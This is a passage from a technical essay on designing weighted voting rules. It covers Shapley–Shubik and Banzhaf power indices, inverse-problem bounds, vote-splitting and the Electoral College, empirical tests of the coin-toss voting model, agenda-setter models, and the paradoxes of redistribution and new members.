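Other weights give the same two shares, as long as the large groups have equal weights and the small one has no more than they do. In a random ordering, the small delegate is equally likely to join first, second, third or last. If it is pivotal when it joins third, then it and two large delegates have enough votes to win. Three large delegates must also have enough, because each has at least as many votes as the small one, so the small delegate is not pivotal when it joins last. The same reasoning applies to the other places. The small delegate is therefore pivotal in at most one of the four places, so its share is either 25% or 0 and cannot be 10%.

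Adding more groups of equal size makes the error smaller in percentage points, but the small group still has either no power or as much as each of the others.

Of the 11 distributions of Shapley–Shubik power possible with four members, the closest to this target is 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% and 0, with a total error of 20 points. Minimising the total error would therefore leave a tenth of the people without influence. A designer might still prefer the rule "any three of the four", which has an error of 30 points. Under that rule, the small group has two and a half times its fair share of power, and each large group loses only a sixth of its own.

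### When a few members should hold nearly all the power

A larger body has more rules to choose from, but this does not always help. In *The inverse Banzhaf problem* (2010), Noga Alon and Paul Edelman proved that if $k$ members hold nearly all the power, their shares must be close to shares they could have in a body of just $k$ members. Suppose all the other members together hold at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the normalised Banzhaf power, where $\varepsilon < 1/(k+1)$. Then there is a rule that makes those others null members and changes the power shares by a total of at most

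$$\frac{(2k+1)\,\varepsilon}{1-(k+1)\,\varepsilon} + \varepsilon$$

The proof builds that rule from the original one. If the outcome often depended on the other members' votes with the $k$ main members' votes fixed, the others would often be pivotal and would hold more power than they do. So the main members' votes usually decide the outcome, and under the new rule they always do. This changes the result for few coalitions, so it changes the main members' power only a little.

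Kurz (2014), in *The Inverse Problem for Power Distributions in Committees*, tightens the limit to $(2k+2)\,\varepsilon$ and applies it to a target that gives A 75% of the power, B 25%, and everyone else nothing. With two members, the only possible distributions are 100% for one of them or 50% for each, and the nearest of these are 50 points from the target. If other members hold a share $\varepsilon$, the distribution is within $6\varepsilon$ of a two-member one, so the error is at least 50 points minus $6\varepsilon$. The error is also at least $2\varepsilon$, because the others' share counts once as power they should not have and again as power missing from A and B. These two lower bounds are equal when $\varepsilon$ is 6.25%, so the error is at least 12.5 points however many members the body has.

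The true minimum is probably much higher, since exact calculations for bodies of up to 11 members give 37.8 points or more. Even if the others are allowed a little power, with A meant to have 72.5%, B 22.5% and the rest sharing the remaining 5% equally, the error is still at least 3.75 points.

These limits hold for any rule under which extra support never hurts a proposal, whether or not it uses weights. Kurz proves similar limits for several other indices, including Coleman's two measures and the Holler–Packel index. The same method shows that every such rule misses the 75–25 target by at least 7 points under Holler–Packel. No limit of this form can hold for the Johnston index, which divides the credit for each winning coalition among the members whose departure would make it lose. Kurz left the question open for the Shapley–Shubik index, so anyone using the linear Shapley rule cannot rely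 on these figures.

### Drawing lots between rules

A lottery between voting rules can reach both of these targets exactly. For Nozick's groups, the rule can be "any two large groups" with probability 0.6 and "any three of the four" with probability 0.4. A large group's expected share is then 0.6 × 33.3% + 0.4 × 25% = 30%, and the small group's is 0.4 × 25% = 10%. The normalised Banzhaf index gives the same result, because the members' absolute values add up to 1.5 under both rules. For the 75–25 target, the body can toss a coin between letting A decide alone and requiring A and B to agree. The title of a 2013 paper by Di Giannatale and Passarelli describes this approach as "voting chances instead of voting weights".

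For Nozick's groups, the draw affects the result only when two large groups vote yes and the other two vote no. In that case, a proposal with the support of 60% of the population passes six times in ten.

The lottery could go wrong because the two large groups can repeat a proposal whenever they lose the draw. The chance that they lose three draws in a row is only 6.4%, so the small group's power to block would soon disappear unless the council banned repeat proposals. If the draw comes before the proposals, the large groups can wait until they win one. If it comes after the vote, everybody sees a 60% majority lose by chance. Letting the small delegate vote in four sessions out of ten would avoid the randomness, but it would make it even easier for the large groups to wait.

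The shares are also only averages. The small group has no power in six draws out of ten, which matters a great deal if the council makes its one important decision under one of those draws. The objection is weaker if the council makes hundreds of routine decisions.

A lottery can match any target on average, so such a match counts for little. For example, the council could pick a single delegate to decide everything, with probabilities of 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%. The expected shares would be exactly right, but one time in ten the delegate who represents a tenth of the people would overrule everyone else. A designer who uses a lottery should therefore choose only among rules that would be tolerable on their own.

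### Letting delegations split their votes

The difficulty in Nozick's example comes from treating each group's votes as a single bloc. Suppose each of the three large groups sends three delegates and the small group sends one, and all ten vote separately. Every delegate then has 10% of the Shapley–Shubik power at every quota, so the delegations have 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%.

However, each large delegation would rather vote as a bloc. The table shows the delegations' shares when a proposal needs six of the ten votes to pass.

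| Delegations voting as a bloc | First large | Second large | Third large | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| First | 37.5% | 26.8% | 26.8% | 8.9% |
| First and second | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| All three large | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |

A large delegation increases its share by forming a bloc, whatever the others do. Once all three large delegations form blocs, the small group is a null member again.

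Power shares cannot show whether everyone loses. In *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma*, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022) instead measure how often citizens get their way. In their model, each group decides how to split its votes between two options based on its members' preferences. Suppose 55% of a group's members prefer yes. An extra vote for yes can only make yes more likely to win, which pleases more of the group's members than it disappoints. So the group does best to cast all its votes for yes, whatever the other groups do.

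Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that, for almost any pattern of opinion within and between groups, each group does best by casting all its votes for the side its majority favors. They also prove that if each group has less than half of the votes, some other way of casting them would be better for all groups, so the groups face a prisoner's dilemma. The loss arises because a group that splits 51 to 49 casts the same votes as one that splits 90 to 10. If the votes reflected these margins, groups would lose more of the decisions that divide them evenly and win more of those on which they are nearly unanimous.

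In the paper's example, only three US states vote, with their 2020 electoral votes of 29 each for Florida and New York and 3 for Wyoming. Each state's margin is equally likely to take any value and is independent of the others. The figures below are the paper's payoffs converted into a resident's chance of getting their way.

| How the states cast their votes | Florida | New York | Wyoming |
|---|---|---|---|
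| As blocs | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| In proportion to opinion at home | 66.6% | 66.6% | 51.7% |
| In proportion, with equal total votes | 63.5% | 63.5% | 63.5% |

When all three states vote as blocs, Wyoming has as much power as each of the large states. Splitting the existing votes helps the large states but hurts Wyoming. Everyone gains only if the states split their votes and also have equal weights, so a designer who wants delegations to split their votes has to choose the weights again.

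With many groups, proportional splitting can be better for everyone without any change in weights. If margins are independent between groups and follow the same symmetrical distribution, a group's advantage over a coin toss is roughly proportional to

$$w_i \times \mathrm{Corr}[\Theta,\ \phi(\Theta)]$$

where $w_i$ is its weight, $\Theta$ the margin among its members and $\phi(\Theta)$ the margin in the votes it casts. The correlation is 1 when the votes follow opinion exactly. For bloc votes it is 0.866 if all margins are equally likely, so large and small groups lose about the same fraction.

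The Electoral College, which elects the US president, is close to this case. Nearly all states have given all their electoral votes to the statewide winner since the 1830s. The exceptions are Maine and Nebraska, which award two votes to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district. Kikuchi and Koriyama simulated ten billion elections with the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The last column of the table approximates the Maine and Nebraska method by having every state give two votes to the statewide winner and divide the rest in proportion.

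| Electoral votes of the state | Blocs | Proportional | Two as a bloc, rest proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.6% | 50.7% | 50.8% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 52.2% | 52.3% |
| 29 | 55.6% | 56.5% | 56.4% |
| 55 (California) | 61.8% | 63.1% | 62.5% |

Every state does better under either alternative than under bloc voting. The mixed method is best for states with up to 16 votes, and full proportionality is best for larger ones. The gains are small, at most 1.3 percentage points, and depend on the assumption that no state leans towards one party, which is far from true of California or Wyoming. The proof that some alternative is better for every state than bloc voting does not need this assumption, but the alternative may then be more complicated than a proportional split.

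A state that changes its voting rule alone can leave its own citizens worse off. In 2004, Colorado's voters rejected a proposal to divide the state's electoral votes in proportion, with 34.1% in favour. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a calculation by Beisbart and Bovens that the proposal would have made the state's citizens worse off. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact avoids this problem. Its member states agree to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once they together hold a majority of all electoral votes, so no state has to change alone. The compact may still not benefit every state. In the three-state example, a popular vote would reduce a Wyoming resident's chance from 62.5% to 50.4%.

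For a new body, the simplest solution is to write the split into the charter, for instance by having each constituency elect several representatives in proportion to its votes. Dividing a constituency into equal districts would also give it independent representatives. The charter should use counted votes, because delegations that reported their own margins would have reason to exaggerate them. Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that, in their model, no rule can be efficient and also give every group a reason to report its margin truthfully, unless one group decides everything. A rule is efficient if no other rule could help one group without hurting another. Lotteries between bloc-voting rules are not efficient. A charter also cannot easily stop representatives from the same group from agreeing to vote together, as parties in parliament do.

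### Rules that do not use weights

When no set of weights fits, a council can list its winning coalitions directly. Dhar and colleagues study this approach for the simplest target, equal power for every member. They consider votes between two candidates, using rules that treat both candidates alike and never produce a tie.

With an odd number of members, simple majority gives everyone equal power and avoids ties. With an even number, no set of weights can do both. Members with equal power under a weighted rule are interchangeable, so only the number of members on each side matters, and nothing distinguishes the two sides of a 3–3 split. Giving the chair of a council of six a second vote breaks the ties, but the chair then has 33.3% of the Shapley–Shubik power and each other member has 13.3%.

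An unweighted rule can do better. Dhar and colleagues show a six-member example that Loeb and Conway named "Icos" in 2000. To picture it, seat A, B, C, D and E in that order around a table, with F in the middle. Any four members win. In a 3–3 split, two neighbours win if their third member is either F or the person sitting opposite them. The ten winning trios are therefore:

- with F: ABF, BCF, CDF, DEF and AEF
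- without F: ABD, BCE, ACD, BDE and ACE

The list of winning trios contains ten of the 20 possible trios and includes exactly one side of every 3–3 split. Each member belongs to five of the ten, so each has 16.7% of the Shapley–Shubik power and a Banzhaf index of 31.25%.

Dhar and colleagues prove that a voting rule can give an even number of members equal Shapley–Shubik power without ties if and only if that number is not a power of two. Equal Banzhaf power without ties is possible for every number of members except 2, 4 and 8.

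Counting explains much of this result. Suppose $n$ is even and any coalition of more than half the members wins. Of the $\binom{n}{n/2}$ coalitions with exactly half the members, one from each opposing pair must win. For power to be equal, each member must belong to the same number of these winning halves, which works out at

$$\frac{1}{4}\binom{n}{n/2}$$

This is 20/4 = 5 for six members, but 6/4 for four and 70/4 for eight, which are not whole numbers. Dhar and colleagues show that the result is a whole number exactly when $n$ is not a power of two, and that a suitable list of winning halves then always exists. A separate argument rules out the powers of two for Shapley–Shubik even if smaller coalitions can sometimes win. For Banzhaf, Meyerowitz's 1995 construction works for 16, 32 and all higher powers of two. Because of the counting argument, some coalition of fewer than half the members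 must be able to defeat all the others in this construction.

These rules are most useful for choosing between two candidates. If a six-member council votes on proposals and a tie counts as rejection, one vote each and a quota of four already gives equal power. That rule is less decisive, though, because 22 of the 64 coalitions can pass a proposal, compared with 32 under the six-member rule above. Unweighted rules also cannot solve Nozick's example, because four members' Shapley–Shubik shares are still multiples of one-twelfth.

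The six-member rule would be harder to explain to the public than a list of weights, and equal calculated power may not satisfy the members. A, B and C sit side by side and lose whenever they vote together against the other three. If they are natural allies, they will object to the seating plan, so the council would probably have to draw lots for the seats.

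## Checking the weights against how members really vote

Natural allies can upset any voting rule, but a power index doesn't show this because it is calculated from the rule alone. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) gave two reasons for not using such indices there. They argued that people who use them either leave out what governments want or add it in ways that make the results unstable. They also argued that no index can represent the procedures for passing laws, especially the right to draft a proposal.

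In a two-tier system, preferences matter both when citizens vote at home and when delegates vote in the council. The assumption about how citizens vote is easier to test, because there are thousands of election results to compare it with.

### Are large elections closer?

A citizen decides the vote at home only if everyone else ties. In an electorate of $n$ voters, the chance is about

$$\frac{f(0)}{n}$$

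where $f(0)$ measures how densely election results cluster around a tie when the margin is a share of the votes. If large and small electorates have similar percentage margins, $f(0)$ is the same everywhere and the chance falls as $1/n$. If voters toss coins, percentage margins shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, so $f(0)$ grows as $\sqrt n$ and the chance falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. The square-root rule therefore needs large electorates to produce much closer results than small ones.

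Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, tested the coin-toss model against the votes for US president in each state from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve in which the margin, as a share of the vote, is proportional to $n^\alpha$, where $n$ is the number of voters. If voters tossed coins, $\alpha$ would be −0.5, but the best fit was −0.16, with a standard error of 0.03. A state with four times as many voters as another would have half the margin under the coin-toss model, but only a fifth less on the fitted curve.

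*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* repeats the test for both houses of US state legislatures, both houses of Congress, and national elections in Europe from 1950 to 1998. It leaves out contests in which the loser got less than 10% of the vote. In every case the exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5, and −0.1 roughly fits the results.

Real elections are also close far less often than they would be if voters tossed coins. Gelman and colleagues count about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives over a century. About 500 ended within 1,000 votes, and none ended in a tie. If each had had 200,000 voters tossing coins, about 97% would have ended within 1,000 votes, and about 36 would have been ties.

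*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* uses a simulation to identify the cause. The simulation takes the presidential vote in each congressional district, shifts each year's results so that the national vote splits evenly, and then assigns the districts to states at random. This removes any swing shared by districts in the same state or region. Among the shuffled states, the exponent was −0.494, almost exactly the coin-toss value of −0.5. Real states depart from that value because a recession or a scandal moves many voters at once.

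Very little shared opinion is enough to produce the observed exponent. In one of Gelman and colleagues' models, a population repeatedly divides in half, and each half takes on the leaning of the group it came from, with some chance of switching. A 5% chance of switching at each division gives an exponent of −0.16. The square-root pattern appears only if the chance is above 14.6%. They offer the model as an illustration, not as a description of real voters.

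With an exponent of −0.1, a citizen's chance of deciding the vote at home falls as $n^{-0.9}$, so delegates need power in proportion to $n^{0.9}$. A constituency four times as large should then have about 3.5 times the power, instead of twice the power, as the coin-toss model implies. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* does not recommend this rule, because plain proportionality gives almost the same result and is easier to explain.

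The earlier five-member council has two constituencies of four million citizens each and three of one million each, with votes of 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1. The table shows the influence of a citizen of a large constituency as a multiple of that of a citizen of a small one, calculated from the delegates' Banzhaf index under four assumptions about how citizens vote at home.

| Chance of deciding the vote at home falls as | Quota 6 | Quota 7 |
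|---|---|---|
| $n^{-0.5}$ (coin tosses) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| $n^{-0.84}$ (US presidential votes) | 0.62 | 1.25 |
| $n^{-0.9}$ (all the elections, roughly) | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| $n^{-1}$ (margins unrelated to size) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The quota of 6 is exactly fair under coin tosses and well off under anything resembling the election data.

These were elections between parties or candidates, and citizens rarely vote on the questions that a council decides. Party loyalty may make neighbours vote alike more than they would on a proposal about fish quotas. The elections are strong evidence that voters are not independent, but they do not determine the exponent for a council. The conclusion that proportional votes are "basically fair" also assumes that the delegates' power is proportional to their votes. If votes are modelled as coin tosses, that is accurate to within 10% in the Electoral College, but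 it can be badly wrong in a small council.

Gelman and colleagues also don't want weights that follow the latest results. They simulated the 2000 presidential election by adding random national, regional, state and local swings to the actual votes. A voter's influence varied widely between states, mostly because some states, like New Mexico, were close and others, like Massachusetts, were not. Equalising influence would mean moving electoral votes from New Mexico to Massachusetts, then moving them back if the states' politics shifted.

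### Judging a rule before anyone's preferences are known

Defenders of the indices argue that a constitution should ignore how people vote. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of the EU Council in 1995, where Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom had ten votes each. Equal votes made the four equal in the influence that comes from the voting rule. Nobody expected them to have equal influence over every decision, since that also depends on diplomatic skill and on how much each government cares about the issue. Felsenthal and Machover compare this to equality before the law, which does not promise that everyone will do equally well.

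They accept that an index does not measure how much influence known members now have on known issues. Its main use is to judge rules from behind the veil of ignorance, without knowing the members or the proposals. They argue that a designer in that position must treat every division of the members into yes and no votes as equally likely, which is the same as assuming that each member votes by tossing a fair coin.

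The economist Max Albert objected that ignorance could equally well mean treating every *number* of yes votes as equally likely. In *The voting power approach*, Felsenthal and Machover (2003) respond with the example of 20 voters, who can divide in 1,048,576 ways. Exactly half vote yes in 184,756 of these, and everybody votes yes in only one. They argue that somebody who knew nothing about the voters would be irrational to bet on both results at the same odds. Garrett and Tsebelis make a complaint similar to Albert's in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, arguing that conclusions drawn under uncertainty depend heavily on how the analyst divides up the possible states of the world.

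For the 20 voters, the chance of an even split is 17.6% if all divisions are equally likely and 4.8% if all totals are. Both assumptions treat every voter alike. The second follows from giving all voters the same random probability of voting yes, which is the assumption behind the Shapley–Shubik index. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* points out that counting all voters equally is different from counting all combinations of votes equally. A designer can ignore which countries are rich, or which way they lean, and still account for the tendency of people who live together to agree.

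The veil therefore justifies refusing extra votes to Massachusetts, but it does not justify the square-root rule. Felsenthal and Machover also say that random divisions give the best available estimate of members' actual long-term power, because nobody can foresee future alliances and issues. This is a forecast, and for citizens the evidence counts against it, since every set of elections tested showed shared swings. The claim is more plausible for delegates in a new council, where there may be no voting record to check.

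The two sides agree more than the tone of their dispute suggests. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* accepts rules that ignore the politics of the moment, as long as their assumptions fit real voting on average. Felsenthal and Machover want a single approach that covers both the power that comes from the rule and actual power. The methods below start from the rule and add one fact at a time.

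### Members who vote together

The simplest fact to add is that some members act as a group. In 1977 Guillermo Owen adapted the Shapley–Shubik index to account for "a priori unions", groups that exist before the voting starts. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues describe his model as bargaining at two levels. The unions first bargain with each other as if each were one member. The members of each union then divide the union's share according to what each member could achieve with the other unions if its partners stayed out.

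Equivalently, the ordinary index counts every order in which members can join a coalition, while Owen's counts only the orders in which the members of each union join one directly after another.

In the voting system [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], suppose A, with three votes, forms a union with B, which has one, so that they join one after the other. C, D and E stay separate, and the union is equally likely to come after none, one, two or all three of them. If one or two have already joined, A completes the four votes whether it goes before or after B. If none has joined, whichever of A and B goes second completes the total; if all three have, whichever goes first does. A is therefore pivotal in 75% of the orders and B in 25%, compared with 60% and 10% without the union.

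The table gives the members' shares for several unions.

| Union | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A and B | 75% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 50% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| B, C and D | 33.3% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| B, C, D and E | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

B and C lose power by uniting, while D and E gain. When B, C and D unite, E has as much power as A despite having a third as many votes. It is hard to guess which alliances matter, so a designer has to calculate the effect of each one.

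Members also have a reason to form blocs after the rule is in place. Take nine voters with one vote each, a simple majority and coin-toss voting. Each decides the outcome 27.3% of the time. Suppose three of them agree to all vote for whatever most of the three prefer. Each bloc member's chance of deciding the outcome rises to 39.1%, while each outsider's falls to 15.6%, and the average across all nine falls to 23.4%. Gelman and colleagues prove that, under coin-toss voting, no arrangement of blocs can raise the average above its level under a simple majority. The outsiders' loss gives them a reason to form blocs of their own.

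### When somebody else drafts the proposals

Garrett and Tsebelis object that power indices leave out the agenda-setter, the person or body that decides what the members vote on. Felsenthal and Machover reply that several bodies can be modelled as one composite voting rule, and that negotiators work on each draft knowing which votes it will need to pass.

The simplest composite rule treats the drafter as an extra member with a veto. Suppose a proposal needs the drafter's agreement and two votes from a council of three. If everyone votes by coin toss, the drafter is pivotal half the time and each member a quarter of the time. Without the drafter, each member would be pivotal half the time. This rule accounts for the drafter's power to withhold a proposal but not to choose its content.

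Suppose the policy is a number from 0 to 1, with 0 as the status quo. The ideal policies of members A, B and C are 0.2, 0.35 and 0.8, and the drafter's is 0.9. Everyone prefers policies closer to their own ideal. If the members could amend freely, they would settle on 0.35, the middle of their three ideals. If they can only accept or reject the drafter's proposal, B will accept anything up to 0.70, which is as far above B's ideal as the status quo is below it. C will accept even higher policies, so the drafter proposes 0.70 and gets it.

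*Strategic Power Revisited* (Napel and Widgrén, 2002) measures power in such a situation by comparing the outcome with a "shadow outcome", which is what would have happened if a single player had acted differently or had different preferences. If B's ideal rises by 0.01, the outcome rises by 0.02, while small changes in anyone else's ideal have no effect. With larger changes, the drafter could shift the outcome most. A drafter who wanted to keep the status quo could hold the policy at 0, a shift of 0.70, whereas a change in one member's ideal could shift the outcome by at most 0.30 for B or C and 0.20 for A.

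Averaging the effect of a small change in a member's ideal outcome over many possible sets of preferences gives a measure that does not depend on one particular case. In a council of three without a drafter, such a change moves the outcome by the same amount if the member is in the middle and has no effect otherwise. If the ideals are independent draws from the same distribution, each member's average effect is one third, which is its Shapley–Shubik index. With yes-or-no choices and equally likely divisions, the average is the Banzhaf index. Both indices are therefore special cases of this strategic measure.

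Napel and Widgrén also warn against confusing power with success. They think Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt did this when they rated members by how close outcomes are to their wishes. Suppose three members choose between −1, 0 and 1, with 0 as the status quo. The first always wants 0, and the other two are equally likely to want any of the three. The outcome changes only when those two agree on −1 or on 1, which happens in two cases out of nine. Over all nine cases, the outcome is on average 2/9 away from the first member's wish and 4/9 away from each of the others'. The first member therefore scores best, even though taking away its vote would change none of the outcomes.

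Strategic models need assumptions about what everyone wants, and the drafter's advantage depends on them. If B's ideal had been 0.1, with A's and C's unchanged, the drafter could have got no more than 0.4. Napel and Widgrén therefore see a place for both approaches. They think the veil is right for judging which weights are fair, but that a government estimating its influence over the next few years should use what it knows about preferences.

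A recent model of the EU Council lies between the two. Petróczy and Csató report that Kleinowski (2024) drops the assumption that all coalitions are equally likely and excludes those ruled out by the European Commission's role as agenda-setter. In a 2025 study, he found that the seven most populous countries became substantially better able to block proposals after the United Kingdom left. A designer can run the same kind of test for any body whose drafter would never put some proposals forward, though the result depends on which coalitions the analyst removes.

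### Do power shares predict who gains?

If power indices measure something real, members with more power should get more out of the body. The strongest figure comes from Kauppi and Widgrén (2004), who related power to shares of the EU budget. According to Petróczy and Csató, power politics could explain as much as 90% of the budget shares in that study. They add that its role may be smaller, citing a 2016 study by Zaporozhets and her co-authors that still found power to be a significant driver.

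A close fit of this kind is weaker evidence than the 90% figure suggests. Large countries have more power and also more farmers and poor regions, so their budget shares would be larger even if voting did not matter. Comparing countries with similar needs but different power is more informative, so a study that tests needs as a rival explanation deserves more weight. Kurz and colleagues cite studies of public spending in the US federal government, the American states and the EU Council that also support the general idea that votes matter. These studies are much weaker evidence about which index is right, because the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik shares are often similar.

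Evidence from companies distinguishes the two indices more clearly. Felsenthal and Machover report that in Leech's study of large corporations, the Banzhaf index agreed much better than the Shapley–Shubik index with expert judgement of the big shareholders' real power.

Laboratory experiments can hold needs and history constant, unlike studies of budget data. *Choosing Voting Systems behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2014) tests experimentally which voting systems people prefer for a committee whose members each represent a group, instead of deducing the answer from the square-root rule or the linear Shapley rule. These preferences are evidence of whether people will accept a rule as fair, but not of what members would gain by bargaining under it.

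Testing the nucleolus against the Shapley–Shubik index would require participants to bargain. If five people with 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes repeatedly divided a sum of money by simple majority, the person with three votes should average about 43% of it if the nucleolus is right and 60% if the Shapley–Shubik index is. The body being studied would also have to divide money, because the result would be weak evidence about a council that votes on regulations.

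### Tests to run before adopting the weights

A designer with a preferred rule and one or two alternatives can run four tests. The five-member council, with votes of 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1, shows how the tests work.

1. **Closeness at home.** Calculate citizens' influence with the chance of deciding the local vote falling as $n^{-0.5}$, $n^{-0.9}$ and $n^{-1}$. Give the last two more weight, since they are nearer to real elections. Change the rule if a rival is more equal under both. Here the designer should move from a quota of 6 to 7, because citizens of the large constituencies then have between 1 and 1.15 times the influence of the others, instead of about half.

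2. **Likely alliances.** List the groups with a lasting reason to vote together, such as a customs union or companies with the same owner, and calculate Owen shares for each. Change the rule if a likely alliance would make another member null or gain a veto that nobody intended. At a quota of 7, one large and one small delegate can together block everything, which they cannot do at 6. The two large delegates can pass anything at either quota. Votes of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 with a quota of 7 would prevent this, but under the $n^{-0.9}$ assumption a citizen of a large constituency would then have only 40% of the influence of a citizen of a small one. That price is worth paying only if the alliance is probable.

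3. **The drafter.** If one body writes the proposals, add it as a member with a veto, and then try a simple model of preferences with several different distributions. If the drafter's wishes determine most outcomes under all of them, new weights will help little. Letting the members amend proposals would do more, as it brought the policy down from 0.70 to 0.35 in the example.

4. **Past votes.** If an earlier body left records, count how often each pair of members agreed. Rates close to one half fit the Banzhaf index and rates close to two-thirds fit Shapley–Shubik. If a few pairs agree far more often than the rest, neither index fits, and the designer should return to the test for alliances.

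The tests will nearly always find some member with less influence than its target. The designer should correct the shortfall if the member's size or the procedure causes it, because it would then affect any government in that position. A member that is rarely pivotal because it usually disagrees with everybody else has no claim to more votes.

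## Checking what happens when members join, merge or change size

A rule that passes these tests can still go wrong later, when a country joins, a shareholder sells or a census changes the populations. A member sometimes loses power after gaining votes, or gains power after losing them, contrary to what members usually expect.

### More votes, less power

Suppose three members have 40, 40 and 20 votes under simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal, so each has a third of the power. If a reform changes the votes to 60, 15 and 25, the third member gains five votes but loses all its power, because the first member can now decide alone.

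A member can also gain power when it loses votes. Fischer and Schotter (1978), in *The inevitability of the "paradox of redistribution"*, give the example of a body that needs more than 70% of the votes to act, with members holding 55%, 35% and 10%. Nothing can pass unless the first two members agree, and the third member's vote never matters, so the first two each have half the power. If the votes change to 50%, 25% and 25%, the first member needs only one of the others to win, and its Shapley–Shubik share of power rises to two-thirds.

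Fischer and Schotter prove that, with four or more members and a simple majority, this paradox can occur from any starting set of weights. The weakest of four members can have at most a quarter of the power. Suppose a redistribution gives that member 10% of the votes, two others 44% each and the fourth 2%. Any two of the first three can now win, so the member that was weakest has a third of the power. Its new share can also be below 10%, as long as the fourth member's is smaller still. For an arbitrary quota of at least half, the proof needs six members under the Banzhaf index and seven under Shapley–Shubik.

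To see how often the paradox occurs, they drew pairs of random weight lists and compared them. Under simple majority, some member gained power while losing votes in about 6% of the pairs with three members and about 30% of those with six. Real reforms rarely replace all the weights at random, so the paradox is probably less common when a council adjusts its votes slightly.

Fischer and Schotter's real example is a reform of the International Monetary Fund in which 38 countries lost voting weight but gained Banzhaf power. The reform also raised the quota from 80% to 85%, which by itself tends to increase small members' normalised Banzhaf shares. Fischer and Schotter rightly say that the paradox can occur without a change of quota, but the figure of 38 does not separate the effect of the new weights from that of the higher quota.

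A new member can give power to an existing member that had none. If two members have 2 votes and 1 vote under simple majority, the second has no power. When a third member with 2 votes joins, a proposal needs three of the five votes, and any two members can pass it. The member with one vote now has a third of the power, although its share of the votes has fallen from 33% to 20%.

Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, called this the paradox of new members. They found it had happened when new states joined the US Electoral College and when the European Community enlarged in 1973. The 1973 enlargement gave Luxembourg some voting power even though its share of the total vote fell. The paradox also appears in laboratory experiments. When people divide a budget by weighted voting, an existing member can earn more on average after a newcomer joins.

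### Defect of the index or fact about voting

The table shows one member's position before and after four changes. In the third, the first member gives one of its votes to the second. In the fourth, taken from *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014), the first member takes over a member with one vote.

| Change | Share of votes | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf | Absolute Banzhaf |
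|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution: [71; 55, 35, 10] to [71; 50, 25, 25], first member | 55% to 50% | 50% to 66.7% | 50% to 60% | 50% to 75% |
| New member: [2; 2, 1] to [3; 2, 2, 1], member with one vote | 33.3% to 20% | 0 to 33.3% | 0 to 33.3% | 0 to 50% |
| Gift: [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1] to [8; 4, 4, 1, 1, 1], first member | 45.5% to 36.4% | 55% to 50% | 47.4% to 50% | 56.3% to 50% |
| Takeover: [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] to [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1], first member | 37.5% to 43.8% | 52.4% to 53.3% | 47.8% to 47.2% | 51.6% to 53.1% |

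In the first two rows, all three measures of power rise while the share of votes falls. The member is pivotal more often, so the paradox comes from the voting rule itself. In the last two rows, only the normalised Banzhaf index moves in the unexpected direction. The gift reduces the first member's chance of being pivotal, but it also turns the three smallest members into null members. The total of all members' chances therefore shrinks, and the first member's share of it grows.

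Felsenthal and Machover make nearly the same distinction, according to Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*. They see nothing paradoxical in the effect of new members. They also accept that a member can gain power in a general redistribution of votes, since transfers among the other members could explain it. But they object if a member gains power by giving votes to one other member, or if a bloc has less power than its strongest part had alone. Both can happen under the normalised Banzhaf index, which they therefore call "seriously flawed", but neither can happen under the absolute Banzhaf index or the Shapley–Shubik index.

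Holler and Napel (2004), in *Monotonicity of Power and Power Measures*, doubt that failing such tests should disqualify an index. If power can fall as votes rise, an index that always ranks members by their votes cannot show a designer when this happens. They point out that a member with moderate views can be pivotal more often than a member with extreme views and slightly more votes. They also quote Brams and Affuso, who blamed surprise at such results on "a limitation in our thinking and models, not an aberration in the phenomenon".

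This is a good defence of measures that include members' opinions or alliances. It does not apply to the normalised Banzhaf index in the last two rows, which ignores opinions and gives the odd result because it divides by the total. The absolute Banzhaf value and the Shapley–Shubik share are therefore better for comparing a body before and after a change.

Laruelle and Valenciano test the paradoxes with a more general measure, a member's chance of being decisive under any given pattern of voting. They prove that, if the voting pattern stays the same, giving votes away never raises this chance and taking over another member never lowers it. But a member's chance can fall if another member starts copying its votes.

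In their example, three members decide by simple majority, and more than half the time the first and third vote yes while the second votes no. The first member is decisive in 75% of votes. If the second member begins to copy the first, this falls to 25%, because all three usually agree, and when they do, no single vote changes the outcome. Yet the first member now in effect controls two of the three votes and always gets its way. A designer should therefore treat a reliable follower and its leader as one member with their combined votes.

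### Splitting and merging to gain power

A member can also gain or lose power by splitting into smaller members. In [4; 2, 1, 1], every vote is needed, so each member has a third of the power. If the first member splits into two members with one vote each, the four members are equal and the pair has half the power. In [2; 2, 1], the first member has all the power, and the same split leaves the pair with two-thirds.

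The absolute Banzhaf index explains why the two results differ. A step in Aziz and colleagues' proofs implies that when a member splits in two, the parts' absolute values always add up to the original value. The total stays at 25% in the first example and 100% in the second. Only the other members' values change, falling in the first example and rising from zero in the second.

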